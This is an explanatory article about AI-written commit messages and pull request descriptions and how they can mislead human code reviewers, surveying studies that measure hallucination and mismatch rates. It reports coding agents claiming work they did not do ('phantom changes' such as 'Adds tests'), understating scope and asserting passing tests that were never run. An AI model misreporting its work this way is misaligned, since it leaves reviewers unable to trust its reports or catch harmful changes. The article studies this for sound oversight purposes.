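# AI-written summaries of code changes and human code review

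## What is a summary of a code change, and where does a reviewer meet it?

A summary of a code change is a short description, in plain language, of what someone changed in a piece of software and ideally why. Programmers have written these summaries by hand for decades, and coding agents now write them too. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and can propose changes to a project with little human direction. It usually writes the summary in the same session as the code. On many software teams, a second person, the reviewer, has to approve a change before it becomes part of the product, and the summary is normally the first thing the reviewer sees. If the summary is wrong and the reviewer trusts it, they may approve a bad change.

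### From a diff to a merge

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, along with the history of every change. The basic record of a change is the diff, a line-by-line list of what the change adds and removes. A minus sign marks a removed line, a plus sign marks an added line, and an edited line appears as a removal and an addition. Software computes the diff by comparing the files before and after the change, so the diff doesn't depend on anyone's description. A saved change is called a commit, and each commit has a commit message, a short text on what changed and why.

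Programmers usually work on a branch, a line of development separate from the main code, and then open a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists the usual steps on GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code: create a branch, commit to it, open the pull request, discuss and revise, and merge. The change is then part of the main code, and the next version users receive will normally include it.

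GitHub's *Pull requests* lists the tabs on a pull request page. The Conversation tab holds the description, comments and reviews, the Files changed tab holds the diff, and the Checks tab holds the results of automated tests and builds. The page opens on Conversation, so a reviewer sees the author's description first and has to click to see the code. A merge box, separate from the tabs, shows what still blocks a merge, such as a required review or check.

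Google uses its own tools but follows much the same sequence. The code review chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* describes how the author uploads a change with a description, automated checks run, reviewers comment on the diff, the author revises, and a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". The mark means that another engineer has checked that the code is appropriate and "does what the author claims it does". The reviewer therefore judges the code partly against the author's own claim, which works well as long as the claim is complete. One such mark is enough by default, and most changes at Google have exactly one reviewer, so if the description misleads that person, there is usually no other reviewer to catch the mistake.

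Google's *Navigating a CL in review* (a CL, or changelist, is Google's word for one proposed change) advises reviewers to start with the description and the general sense of the change, then look at the most important files, and then go through the rest without missing any. The description serves as a way into the code, and a reviewer who stops after the first step approves the change without having read the code.

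### Three texts and their readers

The commit message lasts longest. Reviewers may look at it, but most of its readers are developers trying to work out, perhaps years later, why a line exists. Google's *Writing good CL descriptions* argues for writing the description carefully because it becomes a permanent part of the project's history, hundreds of people may read it, and the source code may show what the software is doing but not why the code is there. An error in a commit message can therefore mislead people long after the review is over.

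The PR description is the title and body text of a pull request. It may cover many commits, and its main reader is the reviewer. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, went through 22 guides for practitioners and drew out eight things that they recommend including:

- the purpose of the change
- the reason for it
- an explanation of the code
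- links to related issues (an issue is an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests)
- the kind of feedback the author wants
- the order in which to read the files
- an account of the testing
- screenshots, where the change affects what users see

A reviewer can use the diff to check the explanation of the code, but not the reason given for the change or most of what an author might write about testing.

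A work report is an agent's account to its user of what it did, checked and delivered. The reader is whoever assigned the task, and that person may decide based on the report whether to open a pull request at all. The report covers more than a PR description, since it can include commands that failed, tests the agent ran and parts of the task it gave up on. A reader can compare it with the trajectory, the log of the agent's steps, commands and tool outputs. Users of GitHub's agent can open such a log, according to GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026). *Explore Agentic Development*, part of the documentation for the code editor VS Code, lists the commands executed, the files modified and the tests run among the log's contents. Of these, only the files modified would also appear in a diff.

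"Summary" will do as a word for any of these texts.

### When the same agent writes the code and the summary

GitHub sells two products that write PR descriptions, and they involve the human at different points. One is a button that a developer clicks to have the model draft a summary of a change they have made. GitHub tells the developer to review the draft carefully before posting it, and warns elsewhere that a draft may contain inaccurate statements. The developer has just written the code, so they ought to notice if the draft mentions a test that doesn't exist.

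The other product is a full coding agent that researches the repository, edits the code, runs tests, writes the commit messages and can open the pull request, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025), which uses an older name for the product, adds that the agent revises the description as it responds to feedback. This relieves developers of chores, as GitHub says, but Google observes that preparing a change for review also gives its author a moment to read it through and notice what is missing. When an agent prepares the pull request, the reviewer may be the first human to compare the text with the code.

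Reviewers of a colleague's work can also rely on more than the text. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) points to the contributor's track record, familiarity with that part of the code and responsiveness to questions. None of these applies neatly to an agent. A person normally gave the agent its instructions, but the paper treats that person as only a partial substitute, because they can take responsibility for the change and may still be unable to explain it. One reviewer quoted in the paper said "there's no author intent to appeal to". A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), describes code review as an implicit social contract in which contributors make their changes reviewable and reviewers give scarce attention in return. An agent can supply a polished description and tests with almost no human effort, and the reviewer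 may still not know whether any human understands the change.

Some projects respond by requiring a human who can answer for the change. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accept contributions that tools have helped to write. The *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* explicitly cover patches whose changelog a contributor asked an AI tool to write. The contributor must understand everything in the submission and be able to defend it. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* rules forbid AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. An assistant that could not build or test a bug fix must say so.

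This contrast can be overstated. Human authors also write useless descriptions, and Google gives "Fix bug" as an example. They also forget what they did and leave the company. An agent leaves a trajectory, which is a far fuller record than most programmers keep of their work. A reviewer can question an agent too, but its answer is also generated text and needs the same checking as the summary.

Google has long had tools that generate edits across its whole codebase. It asks reviewers to be fairly lenient with these edits because other engineers have already reviewed the process that produces them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a coding agent, which makes new decisions on every task.

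The reviewer most lacks an independent account of what the change was meant to do. If a human wrote the task down, say in an issue, the reviewer can compare the change with the request. But the agent's own text may be the only explanation for anything it did beyond the request.

### An example: the session timeout

Suppose a developer asks an agent to give a function a clearer name. The function decides whether a visitor to a website is still logged in. The agent renames it, and in the same file it also raises the session timeout, the idle time after which the site logs a user out, from 15 minutes to 24 hours. It touches no test file. The example is invented, and the diff, without its position markers, would look like this:

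```diff
auth/session.py
-SESSION_TIMEOUT_MINUTES = 15
+SESSION_TIMEOUT_MINUTES = 1440

-def check_session(session):
+def is_session_valid(session):
     return session.idle_minutes < SESSION_TIMEOUT_MINUTES

auth/login.py
-    if check_session(session):
+    if is_session_valid(session):
```

The rename doesn't affect users, but the new number gives anyone who sits down at an unattended computer a day to use the account instead of 15 minutes. Here are four descriptions an agent might attach to the change.

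| Description | Compared with the change |
| --- | --- |
| Rename `check_session` to `is_session_valid`. Raise the session timeout from 15 minutes to 24 hours. | Accurate |
| Rename `check_session` to `is_session_valid`. Raise the session timeout from 15 minutes to 24 hours. Adds tests. | False claim |
| Rename `check_session` to `is_session_valid`. | Omission |
| Rename `check_session` to `is_session_valid`. Raise the session timeout from 15 minutes to 24 hours. All tests pass. | The diff cannot settle the last sentence |

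A mismatch is any difference in substance between a summary and the change or work it describes. Researchers usually call this "message-code inconsistency". *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) defines it for pull requests as how far the title and body diverge from the code changes.

A false claim is a statement that the change or the trajectory does not support. "Adds tests" is easy to catch, because the list of changed files contains no test file. Gong and colleagues call false claims of this sort "phantom changes". The danger is that a reviewer who doesn't check the list will believe that the new timeout has tests, and may feel less need to think about the timeout themselves.

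An omission leaves out a part of the change that a reviewer would want to know about. Gong and colleagues' category "scope understated" is close to this. Every statement in the rename-only description is true, so checking them one by one won't reveal the omission. To find it, the reviewer has to go through the diff and check whether the description accounts for each changed line. A reviewer who expects a rename may well overlook `1440`.

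Deciding what counts as an omission takes judgment. None of the four descriptions mentions the edit to `auth/login.py`, and nobody would mind, since renaming a function obviously means updating the places that use it.

"All tests pass" is unverifiable from the diff alone, but a reviewer can check it against other records. If the trajectory contains a complete test run with no failures, the claim is true. If the agent never ran the tests, the claim is false, and comparing the summary with the code will never reveal that. The Checks tab may also show results from tests that the project's own systems ran. Even a true claim can be of little use, because if no existing test covers the timeout, all the tests will pass whether it is set to 15 minutes, 24 hours or a year.

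Statements about why a change was made are even harder to check. If the agent had added "users complained about being logged out", the reviewer couldn't verify it from the diff or any test result. They would need to see the complaints or ask someone who had.

### The weak-link hypothesis

The hypothesis is that AI-written summaries cause human code reviewers to let through bad changes they would otherwise have stopped. For that to happen with a given change, all of the following must hold.

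1. **A wrong summary.** The text contains a false claim or an omission about something that matters, meaning that an accurate text would have led the reviewer to object or look harder.
2. **Reliance.** The reviewer goes by the summary instead of the diff, at least for the part of the change where the two differ.
3. **A miss by everything else.** Automated tests, other reviewers and any further checks also fail to catch the problem before the merge.

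The argument fails for a change if any link is missing. If the description gives the new timeout and the reviewer approves it anyway, the site has a bad timeout, but the summary didn't cause it. Omitting the timeout does no harm if the reviewer opens Files changed and asks about `1440`, or if an old test fails because it expects a logout after 15 minutes. Some agent-written pull requests get no human review, and the problem there is the missing reviewer, whatever the description contains.

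The chain can also be put as a product. Write W for a wrong summary, R for reliance and M for a miss by everything else. Then the share of changes that go wrong in this way is

P(W) × P(R given W) × P(M given W and R).

With made-up figures, if 2% of summaries are wrong about something that matters, reviewers rely on a quarter of those, and other checks miss half of what remains, the result is 0.25%, or one change in 400. The "given" terms matter because the wrong summaries may not be average cases, so multiplying the average error rate by the average rate of reliance across all pull requests could give the wrong answer. The true figure would be lower if wrong summaries cluster in obviously careless pull requests that reviewers distrust on sight, and higher if they cluster in large, tangled changes, where the diff is hardest to read and the tests are least thorough.

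Each link also needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can measure how often summaries are wrong by comparing them with diffs and trajectories, without involving reviewers. To measure reliance, they have to observe reviewers at work or run experiments on them. Evidence for the last link comes from test results, what second reviewers catch, and faults that turn up after a merge. A high error rate doesn't show that reviewers believe the summaries, and reliance on them would not be alarming if they were nearly always right.

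An experiment could connect the first two links directly by randomly assigning reviewers an accurate or an inaccurate AI-written description of the same change and counting how many in each group notice the 24-hour timeout.

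## How do language models write these summaries, and where do errors enter?

The simplest way to get a commit message from a language model is to paste in the diff and ask for one. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) tried a prompt like this in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, giving the model a diff and asking for a commit message within 50 words. The model writes the message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the prompt and the text so far. No step checks the finished message against the code. This usually works, because a diff that renames a function also makes the words "rename function" likely. Errors occur when the likely sentence isn't true, and that depends a great deal on what information the model is given.

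### What the model sees, and what it doesn't

A model given only the diff could describe the session-timeout change quite well, since the diff shows both the rename and the jump from 15 to 1440. The diff would not show who asked for the change or whether anyone ran the tests. The model would also miss the surrounding code. *CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a diff can show an edited function without the class that contains it or the data it depends on.

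Some tools add context from the repository. *CoRaCMG* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches the project's history for the earlier diff most like the new one, then puts that diff and its message into the prompt as an example. Other tools add the text of a related issue or pull request.

A coding agent that writes its summary at the end of a session also has the user's request, its own commands and the test output, as far as these fit into the text the model can take in at once. The reason for a change is therefore often available to it. But the record of the session also contains plans the agent dropped and edits it later undid, so an agent that doesn't reread the final diff could easily describe work that is no longer there. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods for generating commit messages use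 less information than this, working mainly from the diff, and only some add issues or pull requests.

Datasets also tend to limit the length of diffs, so published results mostly describe small changes, even though reviewers are most tempted to rely on a summary when the change is large. *CoCoRerank* (Jia, Du and Li, 2026) lists the caps that earlier datasets put on diff size, which range from 100 tokens in a 2017 collection to 512 in a 2024 one. Its own collection allows far longer diffs. About a third of its diffs have at least 1,024 tokens, and 12% have at least 4,096. Xiong and colleagues leave out every diff over 300 lines.

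Examples in the prompt also take up space that the diff could use. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning*, gave models up to 128 examples and cut each to an equal share of the available length. With 16 examples, the setting that worked best, each could fill at most a seventeenth of that length. This matters less now that models accept much longer inputs, but a large enough pull request or a long enough session can still exceed the limit. If part of the diff is cut off, the model will write just as fluent a message about the part it receives.

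The length of the output is also limited. Many projects want messages in the form `type(scope): subject`, for example `fix(auth): correct session timeout`, and in Jia and colleagues' collection 96% of the subjects have fewer than 16 tokens. The program in *CommitLLM* (Haque, Patel and Raychura, 2026) stops the model after 20 tokens and keeps only the first line. On a test of 50 commits, 98% of the results had an acceptable format, compared with 22% for the unmodified model. But `refactor(auth): rename check_session to is_session_valid` would use most of the 20 tokens, leaving little room to mention the timeout. Haque and colleagues also report better quality scores from a model acting as judge, but they switched to a smaller judge for the final version, so it's hard to say how much the quality improved.

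### From templates to prompts

The first tools, from around 2010, extracted facts from the code change and put them into hand-written templates. They could describe what had changed if it matched a known pattern, but gave little information about why. Some later tools found the most similar earlier change and reused its message, which works only if the two changes really are alike.

From 2017, researchers treated the task as translation from diffs into English and trained neural networks on large numbers of diffs paired with developers' messages. These networks reproduced the habits of the developers, who often write very little. Their performance also fell on projects they hadn't seen in training, by 27% to 73% in earlier work that Wu and colleagues cite.

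General-purpose language models then made the special training largely unnecessary. Wu and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their results are dated, but they show a large improvement over the older tools. Three human raters scored messages from 1 to 5 for how much important information they contained. On a long-established benchmark, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4.08, the developers' own messages scored 3.55, and the best of the older neural tools scored 3.15.

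Xiong and colleagues ran a similar comparison with somewhat newer models and measured correctness and completeness separately. The developers' messages scored 2.78 for correctness and only 1.55 for completeness, partly because many were messages like "fix bug". The best performer, DeepSeek-R1 with a retrieved example, scored 3.81 and 3.22. Every model they tested, with or without an example, scored lower on completeness than on correctness. Short messages are bound to leave things out, but these results suggest that omissions deserve at least as much attention as false claims.

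### Where the errors come from

The reason for a change is often missing from the diff. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation*, give the example of a commit in the Apache Isis project that updated a software library, Javassist. The model's message reports the old and new version numbers correctly but doesn't mention the problem in the related issue, a memory leak in which the program kept creating new helper objects instead of reusing old ones. When Zhou and colleagues gave the issue to an existing tool that matches issues with the commits that fix them, it ranked this commit 249th among the candidates. The developer's message, "Bumping version of javassist to latest", doesn't mention the leak either.

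A model that doesn't know why a developer made a change can also guess. Zhou and colleagues' own system, TraceMsg, prompts a model for the most plausible reason behind a diff, and they accept that this first attempt may be inaccurate or too general. The system then rewrites the reason using a particular issue report. This works well for matching commits to issues, ranking the right commit first for 89% of issues on average. But the same commit can get different reasons for different issues, and they can't all be why the developer made the change. Zhou and colleagues use the rewritten reasons only to rank commits, where a wrong one does limited harm. In a message to a reviewer, the same technique could give a believable but wrong reason for the change.

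Unrelated edits in one commit cause a different kind of failure. Xiong and colleagues examined 220 of DeepSeek-R1's lowest-scoring messages and found cases where the developer's message described the main edit but the model's described a minor one. They count this as the model losing focus, but a reviewer might disagree. In the session-timeout example, the rename is the "main" edit, yet a message that mentioned only the timeout would be far more useful than one that mentioned only the rename. If researchers treat the developer's one-line message as the right answer, a tool can lose points for mentioning something the developer left out.

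A retrieved example can also cause errors. Xiong and colleagues found messages that gave the purpose of an earlier change because its diff looked similar, and others that copied old issue numbers or variable names from the example. Suppose someone had once raised a different timeout with the message "Raise timeout so large uploads finish (#212)". Given that message as an example, a language model might wrongly say that the new session timeout helps with uploads, or cite issue 212, and either detail would be specific enough to reassure a reader.

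Wu and colleagues give a rough idea of how these causes compare. They examined 200 messages that had scored zero on every automatic measure, all from their two best models. They judged 83 to be actually wrong. In 21 of these the diff didn't contain enough information, in 33 the examples were poor or unsuitable, and in 29 the model itself was at fault. Removing the examples fixed all 33 errors in the second group, and switching to GPT-4 fixed 23 of the 29 model errors. The 21 cases with too little information are harder to fix, because even a more capable model can't report facts missing from its input.

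Writing a pull request description adds a step, because several commits have to be combined into one account. Tire, Çakar and Tüzün (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Cleaning*, trained four summarization models whose only input was the pull request's commit messages, joined end to end. Such a model has no access to the code. If a commit message is false, the description will probably repeat the error, and if no commit message mentions an edit, the model has no basis for including it. Later commits may also undo earlier ones, in which case the joined messages still describe changes that are no longer in the code.

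The commit messages and descriptions that developers write can be very poor. One pull request in the study has eleven commit messages, including "better javadoc", "fix test" and "meh missed this one", and its description is just an apology for the formatting. Tire and colleagues filtered out cases like this and improved the models' scores by between 8% and 9% on average. The filters check for stock phrases, mismatched lengths and too few shared words, so a well-written but false commit message would pass. A coding agent can avoid much of this problem by reading the combined diff before it writes the description, but it runs the same risk if it works from its own commit messages instead.

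### Why the usual score hid the errors

For most of this history researchers didn't count false statements. They measured how closely the output resembled the developer's message, which they call the reference, and their usual measure was BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, written pₙ, and combines the four shares:

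BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference. Otherwise it equals 1.

A model might write "remove null check in login" when the reference summary is "fix null check in login". A null check tests for a missing value, and without it a program may crash or do something unsafe.

| n | n-grams in the output that match the reference | pₙ |
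| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | null, check, in, login | 4/5 |
| 2 | null check, check in, in login | 3/4 |
| 3 | null check in, check in login | 2/3 |
| 4 | null check in login | 1/2 |

The four shares multiply to 0.2, and the fourth root of 0.2 gives the output a BLEU score of about 0.67. But the output describes a safeguard as removed when the developer had repaired it. "Handle missing user during authentication" is a fair paraphrase of the reference but scores 0 because it shares no words with it. Papers usually multiply BLEU by 100, so the false message would get 67. The three models that Liu and colleagues studied averaged between 15 and 17 on commit messages.

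Wu and colleagues describe a commit whose developer had written the message "more typos". GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote "Fix typo in latexcv", which is correct and more informative, but it scored zero. Of the 200 zero-scoring messages they examined, 117 were fine.

BLEU can also rise without the messages becoming more accurate. When Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-4o a retrieved example, it mostly helped the model match the project's style. The model's BLEU score rose from 9.12 to 17.24, while human ratings of its correctness on a sample of the same data went from 3.19 to 3.16.

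Zeng and colleagues measured the mismatch between automatic scores and human judgment. Six experienced developers rated how accurately commit messages captured what changed and how well they explained why. For 400 generated messages, the researchers compared these ratings with the automatic scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. BLEU's correlation was 0.08 for "what" and 0.10 for "why". METEOR, a related score that also accepts synonyms and different word endings, had the highest correlations of the older measures, at 0.42 and 0.20.

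Bad references explain only part of this. When Zeng and colleagues kept just the 236 commits with good developer messages, BLEU still reached only 0.09 and 0.12. The larger problem is that people can describe the same change correctly in many ways. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the developer wrote about what a new option allows users to do, while the model wrote about the edited functions. Both messages are correct, but they share few words.

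High scores for bad messages, as in the null-check example, seem to be rare, at least with METEOR. Zeng and colleagues looked for messages where METEOR scores and developers' ratings of the "what" differed sharply. They found 101 with high ratings and low METEOR scores, and one with a low rating and a high score. The main problem was that researchers could learn almost nothing from a low score. A false message and a correct one in different words could both score low, so the false ones could stay in the results for years without anyone counting them.

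### Language models as judges

A language model can read the diff and the message together, so it doesn't need a reference message. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a scoring guide and a few examples and asked it to reason step by step. Its ratings correlated with the developers' at 0.65 for "what" and 0.78 for "why", about as well as the developers agreed with one another. Wu and colleagues found a smaller advantage. Their GPT-4 judge reached 0.59 on how informative a message was, compared with 0.29 for BLEU.

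Wan and colleagues replaced the rating scale with five yes-or-no questions. Two of them cover authenticity and comprehensiveness, the qualities most relevant to this topic. Their model judge agreed strongly with humans, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.849. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

These studies provide good evidence that models can compare one message generator with another, but weaker evidence that they can catch a single false clause in an otherwise decent message. Zeng and colleagues found that most of the generated messages were good on "what", so they told the models to write deliberately bad ones for 20% of the sample. Those are presumably easier to spot than subtle mistakes. Any judge that sees only the diff and the message can check whether the message gives a reason and whether that reason is plausible, but can't confirm that it is the true reason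 if the diff doesn't show it.

### Counting false messages by hand

Liu and colleagues counted hallucinations, meaning text that contradicts the model's input or is made up, in commit messages and code review comments. For a review comment, the model takes the reviewer's role and has to point out a problem in the diff.

They used three models: CCT5, a small model with 220 million parameters built for code changes, and two general ones, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with roughly 8 and 7 billion. They fine-tuned all three, which means training them further on developers' messages and comments. Each model then wrote messages for 268 diffs and review comments for 264 others, 1,596 texts in all. Two of the researchers labelled these with a flowchart:

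1. If the text means the same as what the developer wrote, it is not a hallucination.
2. If it differs but doesn't clearly conflict with the diff, the task or itself, it still isn't one, and the annotator marks it as informative or uninformative.
3. If it does conflict, it is a hallucination, and the annotator picks a type.
4. If the annotator would need outside facts to decide, the label is "unsure".

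| Model | Hallucinated commit messages | Unsure | Hallucinated review comments | Unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCT5 | 19.5% | 5.6% | 47.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.6% | 16.4% | 46.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 15.3% | 42.8% | 43.2% |

Liu and colleagues report hallucinations in about 20% of generated commit messages and about 50% of generated review comments. On review comments, CCT5 had the highest BLEU score of the three models but also the most hallucinations, so a higher score did not indicate fewer hallucinations.

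About nine in ten hallucinated commit messages contradicted or misinterpreted the diff. The review comments had more kinds of errors. One comment from CCT5 suggested replacing the name `orderPathKey`, which appeared nowhere in the change. 14% of CCT5's comments were illogical in themselves, and one model's comment requested a test that something was a `dict` "and not a `dict`". Llama and Qwen more often described the change instead of reviewing it.

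The 20% figure doesn't count omissions. Under the annotation rules, a commit message that says something true about the change counts as informative even if it is incomplete. "Rename `check_session` to `is_session_valid`" would count as informative even if the same commit also changed the timeout. Between 42% and 48% of the commit messages were rated informative, and the study doesn't report how many of those left out something a reviewer would want to know.

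Made-up reasons can also go uncounted. Under the rules, a stated reason that fits the diff but needs checking against outside facts is marked "unsure". Counting every unsure message as false would raise the commit message rates to 25% for CCT5, 38% for Llama and 30% for Qwen. These are upper limits, since many of those messages may well be true.

Some of the labels are questionable. In a second trial round, the two annotators' agreement on commit messages was only 0.38 (kappa), and it rose to 0.96 after they discussed their disagreements. They then split the remaining texts and checked each other's work.

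One of the paper's examples of hallucination looks mislabeled. Nomad, a program for running software across many machines, can restore its list of servers from a file called `peers.json`. For a change to this feature, CCT5 wrote "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3". Liu and colleagues call this a hallucination and say the change adds support for versions below 3. But the diff in their appendix keeps the existing method for versions below 3 and adds a new one for version 3 and up. The developer's message says "Add support in nomad for supporting raft 3 protocol peers.json". The model's "fix" may have been a bit imprecise, but the version was correct. One doubtful label doesn't invalidate the study, but it does show that even people looking for mismatches, with the diff in front of them, can misread a change of a few lines.

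### Evidence on larger models

The 20% figure comes from small models, so it is not a reliable estimate of a coding agent's error rate in 2026. Liu and colleagues left out commercial models because of the cost, and they warn that their results may not carry over. They also tried prompting larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, but dropped them because their BLEU scores were only 9 to 10, against 15 to 17 for the fine-tuned models. That was a poor basis for the choice, because BLEU has little to do with quality. Human raters in the other studies preferred the prompted models' messages to the developers' own.

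The diffs were also short, since they came from the 2024 collection with the 512-token cap, so the study didn't test large changes. Current models very likely misread short diffs less often than these three did, as GPT-4's corrections in Wu and colleagues' study suggested. It is harder to guess whether they are as reliable on large changes, or whether they are any less likely to make up reasons for a change when they aren't given any.

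The closest recent measurement is for a different task, answering questions about code. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) found hallucinations in 58.3% of models' answers on average. OpenAI's o3, one of the best performers overall, had them in 10 of 15 answers, and Grok 4, which had the fewest, in 6 of 15. With only 15 questions per model, these percentages are rough. The newest models tested date from 2025, and explaining how code behaves is usually harder than saying what a diff changed. Still, o3's results show that a model can score well overall and get details wrong.

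Nobody appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' hand count on commit messages and pull request descriptions written by frontier models. Researchers have instead started to examine what agents write in real projects. For example, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares agents' pull request descriptions with the code changes they describe.

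## How often do agents' pull request descriptions misstate the change?

In the largest count so far, Gong and colleagues used a simple formula to score 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and flagged 1.7% of the descriptions as clearly inconsistent with the code. The formula catches some kinds of mismatch far better than others, so the true rate of clear mismatches is probably higher. The figure is also weak evidence about how often agents leave out something important.

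### The pull requests

The requests come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub. It contains 932,791 pull requests, with a cutoff of 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). Its builders searched for traces that agents leave, such as branch names that start with `copilot/` or the words "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in the text (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). Gong and colleagues started from the 33,596 requests in projects with more than 100 stars (roughly, bookmarks, which are a common sign of popularity). They kept closed requests for the six most common kinds of task, in projects with either of two permissive licences. The results therefore describe public projects and the agents of early to mid 2025.

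| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% |
| All five | 23,247 | 406 | 1.7% |

The overall rate is low mainly because Codex, which wrote 72% of the requests, has a low rate. Copilot wrote 12% of the requests but 58% of the flagged ones. The rate also varied by task. It was 4.0% for chores (routine maintenance) and 3.5% for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). For documentation and tests it was 1.0%, although Copilot's rate on tests was 13.7%.

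### Testing the score

Gong and colleagues gave each description a similarity score from 0 to 1, with three parts:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

- **Scope** compares the length of the description with the size of the change.
- **File type** checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among the files the agent changed.
- **Task type** checks whether the wording fits the task's label, such as "bug fix". A GPT model assigned these labels in AIDev, so a wrong label can lower the score of a correct description.

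File type gets the most weight in the score because it is the easiest to verify. A description that scores below 0.61 counts as a high mismatch.

| What is wrong with the description | Scope | File type | Task type | Score | Flagged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File types only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Scope only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | No |
| Task type only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | No |
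| Scope and task type | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |

The score flags, by a margin of 0.01, a description that is wrong only about file types. It never flags one that is wrong only about scope, because such a description scores at least 0.70 however wrong it is. The scope part also checks the description only for length, so three paragraphs about a trivial rename would count as suitable for a large change even if they left out everything else in it.

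In the session-timeout example, the description "Rename `check_session` to `is_session_valid`" would almost certainly pass with a score close to 1, even though it omits the increase from 15 minutes to 24 hours. The description is short, but so is the change. It doesn't mention any files that the agent left alone, and it sounds like refactoring. The score can catch false claims such as "Adds tests".

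The length measure has another weakness, because some agents write more than others regardless of the change. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* that Copilot and Claude Code write long descriptions, while Codex favours headings and lists. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their score may miss subtle mismatches and penalize short but accurate descriptions.

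The 1.7% figure is also sensitive to the cutoff. Gong and colleagues chose 0.61 because it worked best on pull requests they had labelled by hand. When they repeated the choice on different parts of that data, the best value averaged 0.606 with a standard deviation of 0.008, which they take as a sign of stability. But a cutoff of 0.60 would clear every description whose only fault is a complete failure on file types, since those score exactly 0.60. The agents kept the same relative order with cutoffs from 0.55 to 0.65, so the comparison between agents is more robust than the 1.7% figure.

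### Correcting the rate

To check the score, two of the researchers read 600 of the pull requests and marked each description as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.892). For the headline rate, they counted only misaligned descriptions as mismatches, so the rate excludes partially aligned ones.

The score's precision was 74.2%, the share of flagged descriptions that were real mismatches, and its recall was 54.8%, the share of real mismatches that it flagged. These figures imply that the 600 contained about 42 clear mismatches. The score flagged 31 descriptions, of which 23 were real mismatches and 8 were false alarms, and it missed the other 19 mismatches.

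False alarms make the flagged rate too high and misses make it too low. If precision and recall were the same across all the pull requests, the rate of clear mismatches would be

1.7% × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 2.3%.

A reviewer who handled 20 agent-written requests a week would then meet a clear mismatch about once a fortnight.

This estimate is rough because the 600 weren't a simple random sample. Gong and colleagues sampled separately from groups defined by agent, task type and score, which gave them more low-scoring descriptions to study. The score flagged about 5% of the sample but only 1.7% of the full set. This difference affects recall because misses come from the unflagged group, which makes up more of the full set than of the sample.

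Another estimate treats flagged and unflagged descriptions separately. In the sample, 19 of the 569 unflagged descriptions, or 3.3%, were clear mismatches. At that rate, the 22,841 unflagged descriptions in the full set would include about 760 mismatches. Adding the roughly 300 real mismatches among the 406 flagged descriptions gives an overall rate of 4.6%. That could well be too high, because the sample may contain too many requests from error-prone agents or with scores just above the cutoff. The published figures aren't enough to determine where between 2.3% and 4.6% the rate lies, or even whether it falls in that range. Gong and colleagues also chose the cutoff using the same 600 requests, which tends to make precision and recall look better than they would on new data.

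The reported 95% confidence interval for the headline rate is 1.6% to 1.9%. It accounts for chance variation in how many descriptions fall below the cutoff but not for errors in the score itself, which matter much more here.

### Kinds of mismatch

Gong and colleagues then read another 374 flagged pull requests, for a total of 974. They found 432 descriptions that were misaligned or partially aligned, and sorted them into eight types. GPT-5.2 drafted the list of types, and two annotators revised it and sorted the descriptions by hand. Phantom changes (claims of work that wasn't implemented) made up 45.4%, understated scope 22.0%, and placeholders (generic or unfinished text) 18.8%.

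These are shares of the 432 cases, not of the 406 flagged requests or of agents' mistakes in general. The researchers found many of the cases using the score, which is good at finding descriptions that mention missing files but bad at finding omissions. The sample therefore probably contains too many phantom changes and too few understated scopes. The finding that phantom changes are twice as common could easily be a result of how the researchers searched for cases.

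The most common type of error varied by agent. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's cases, while understated scope was the main problem for Cursor (52.8%) and Devin (41.0%). Codex's cases were mostly understated scope (41.9%) and placeholders (39.8%). Among task types, understated scope was most common in refactoring, at 40.5%. This is a little worrying because a reviewer who reads "refactor" may not look for a change in behaviour.

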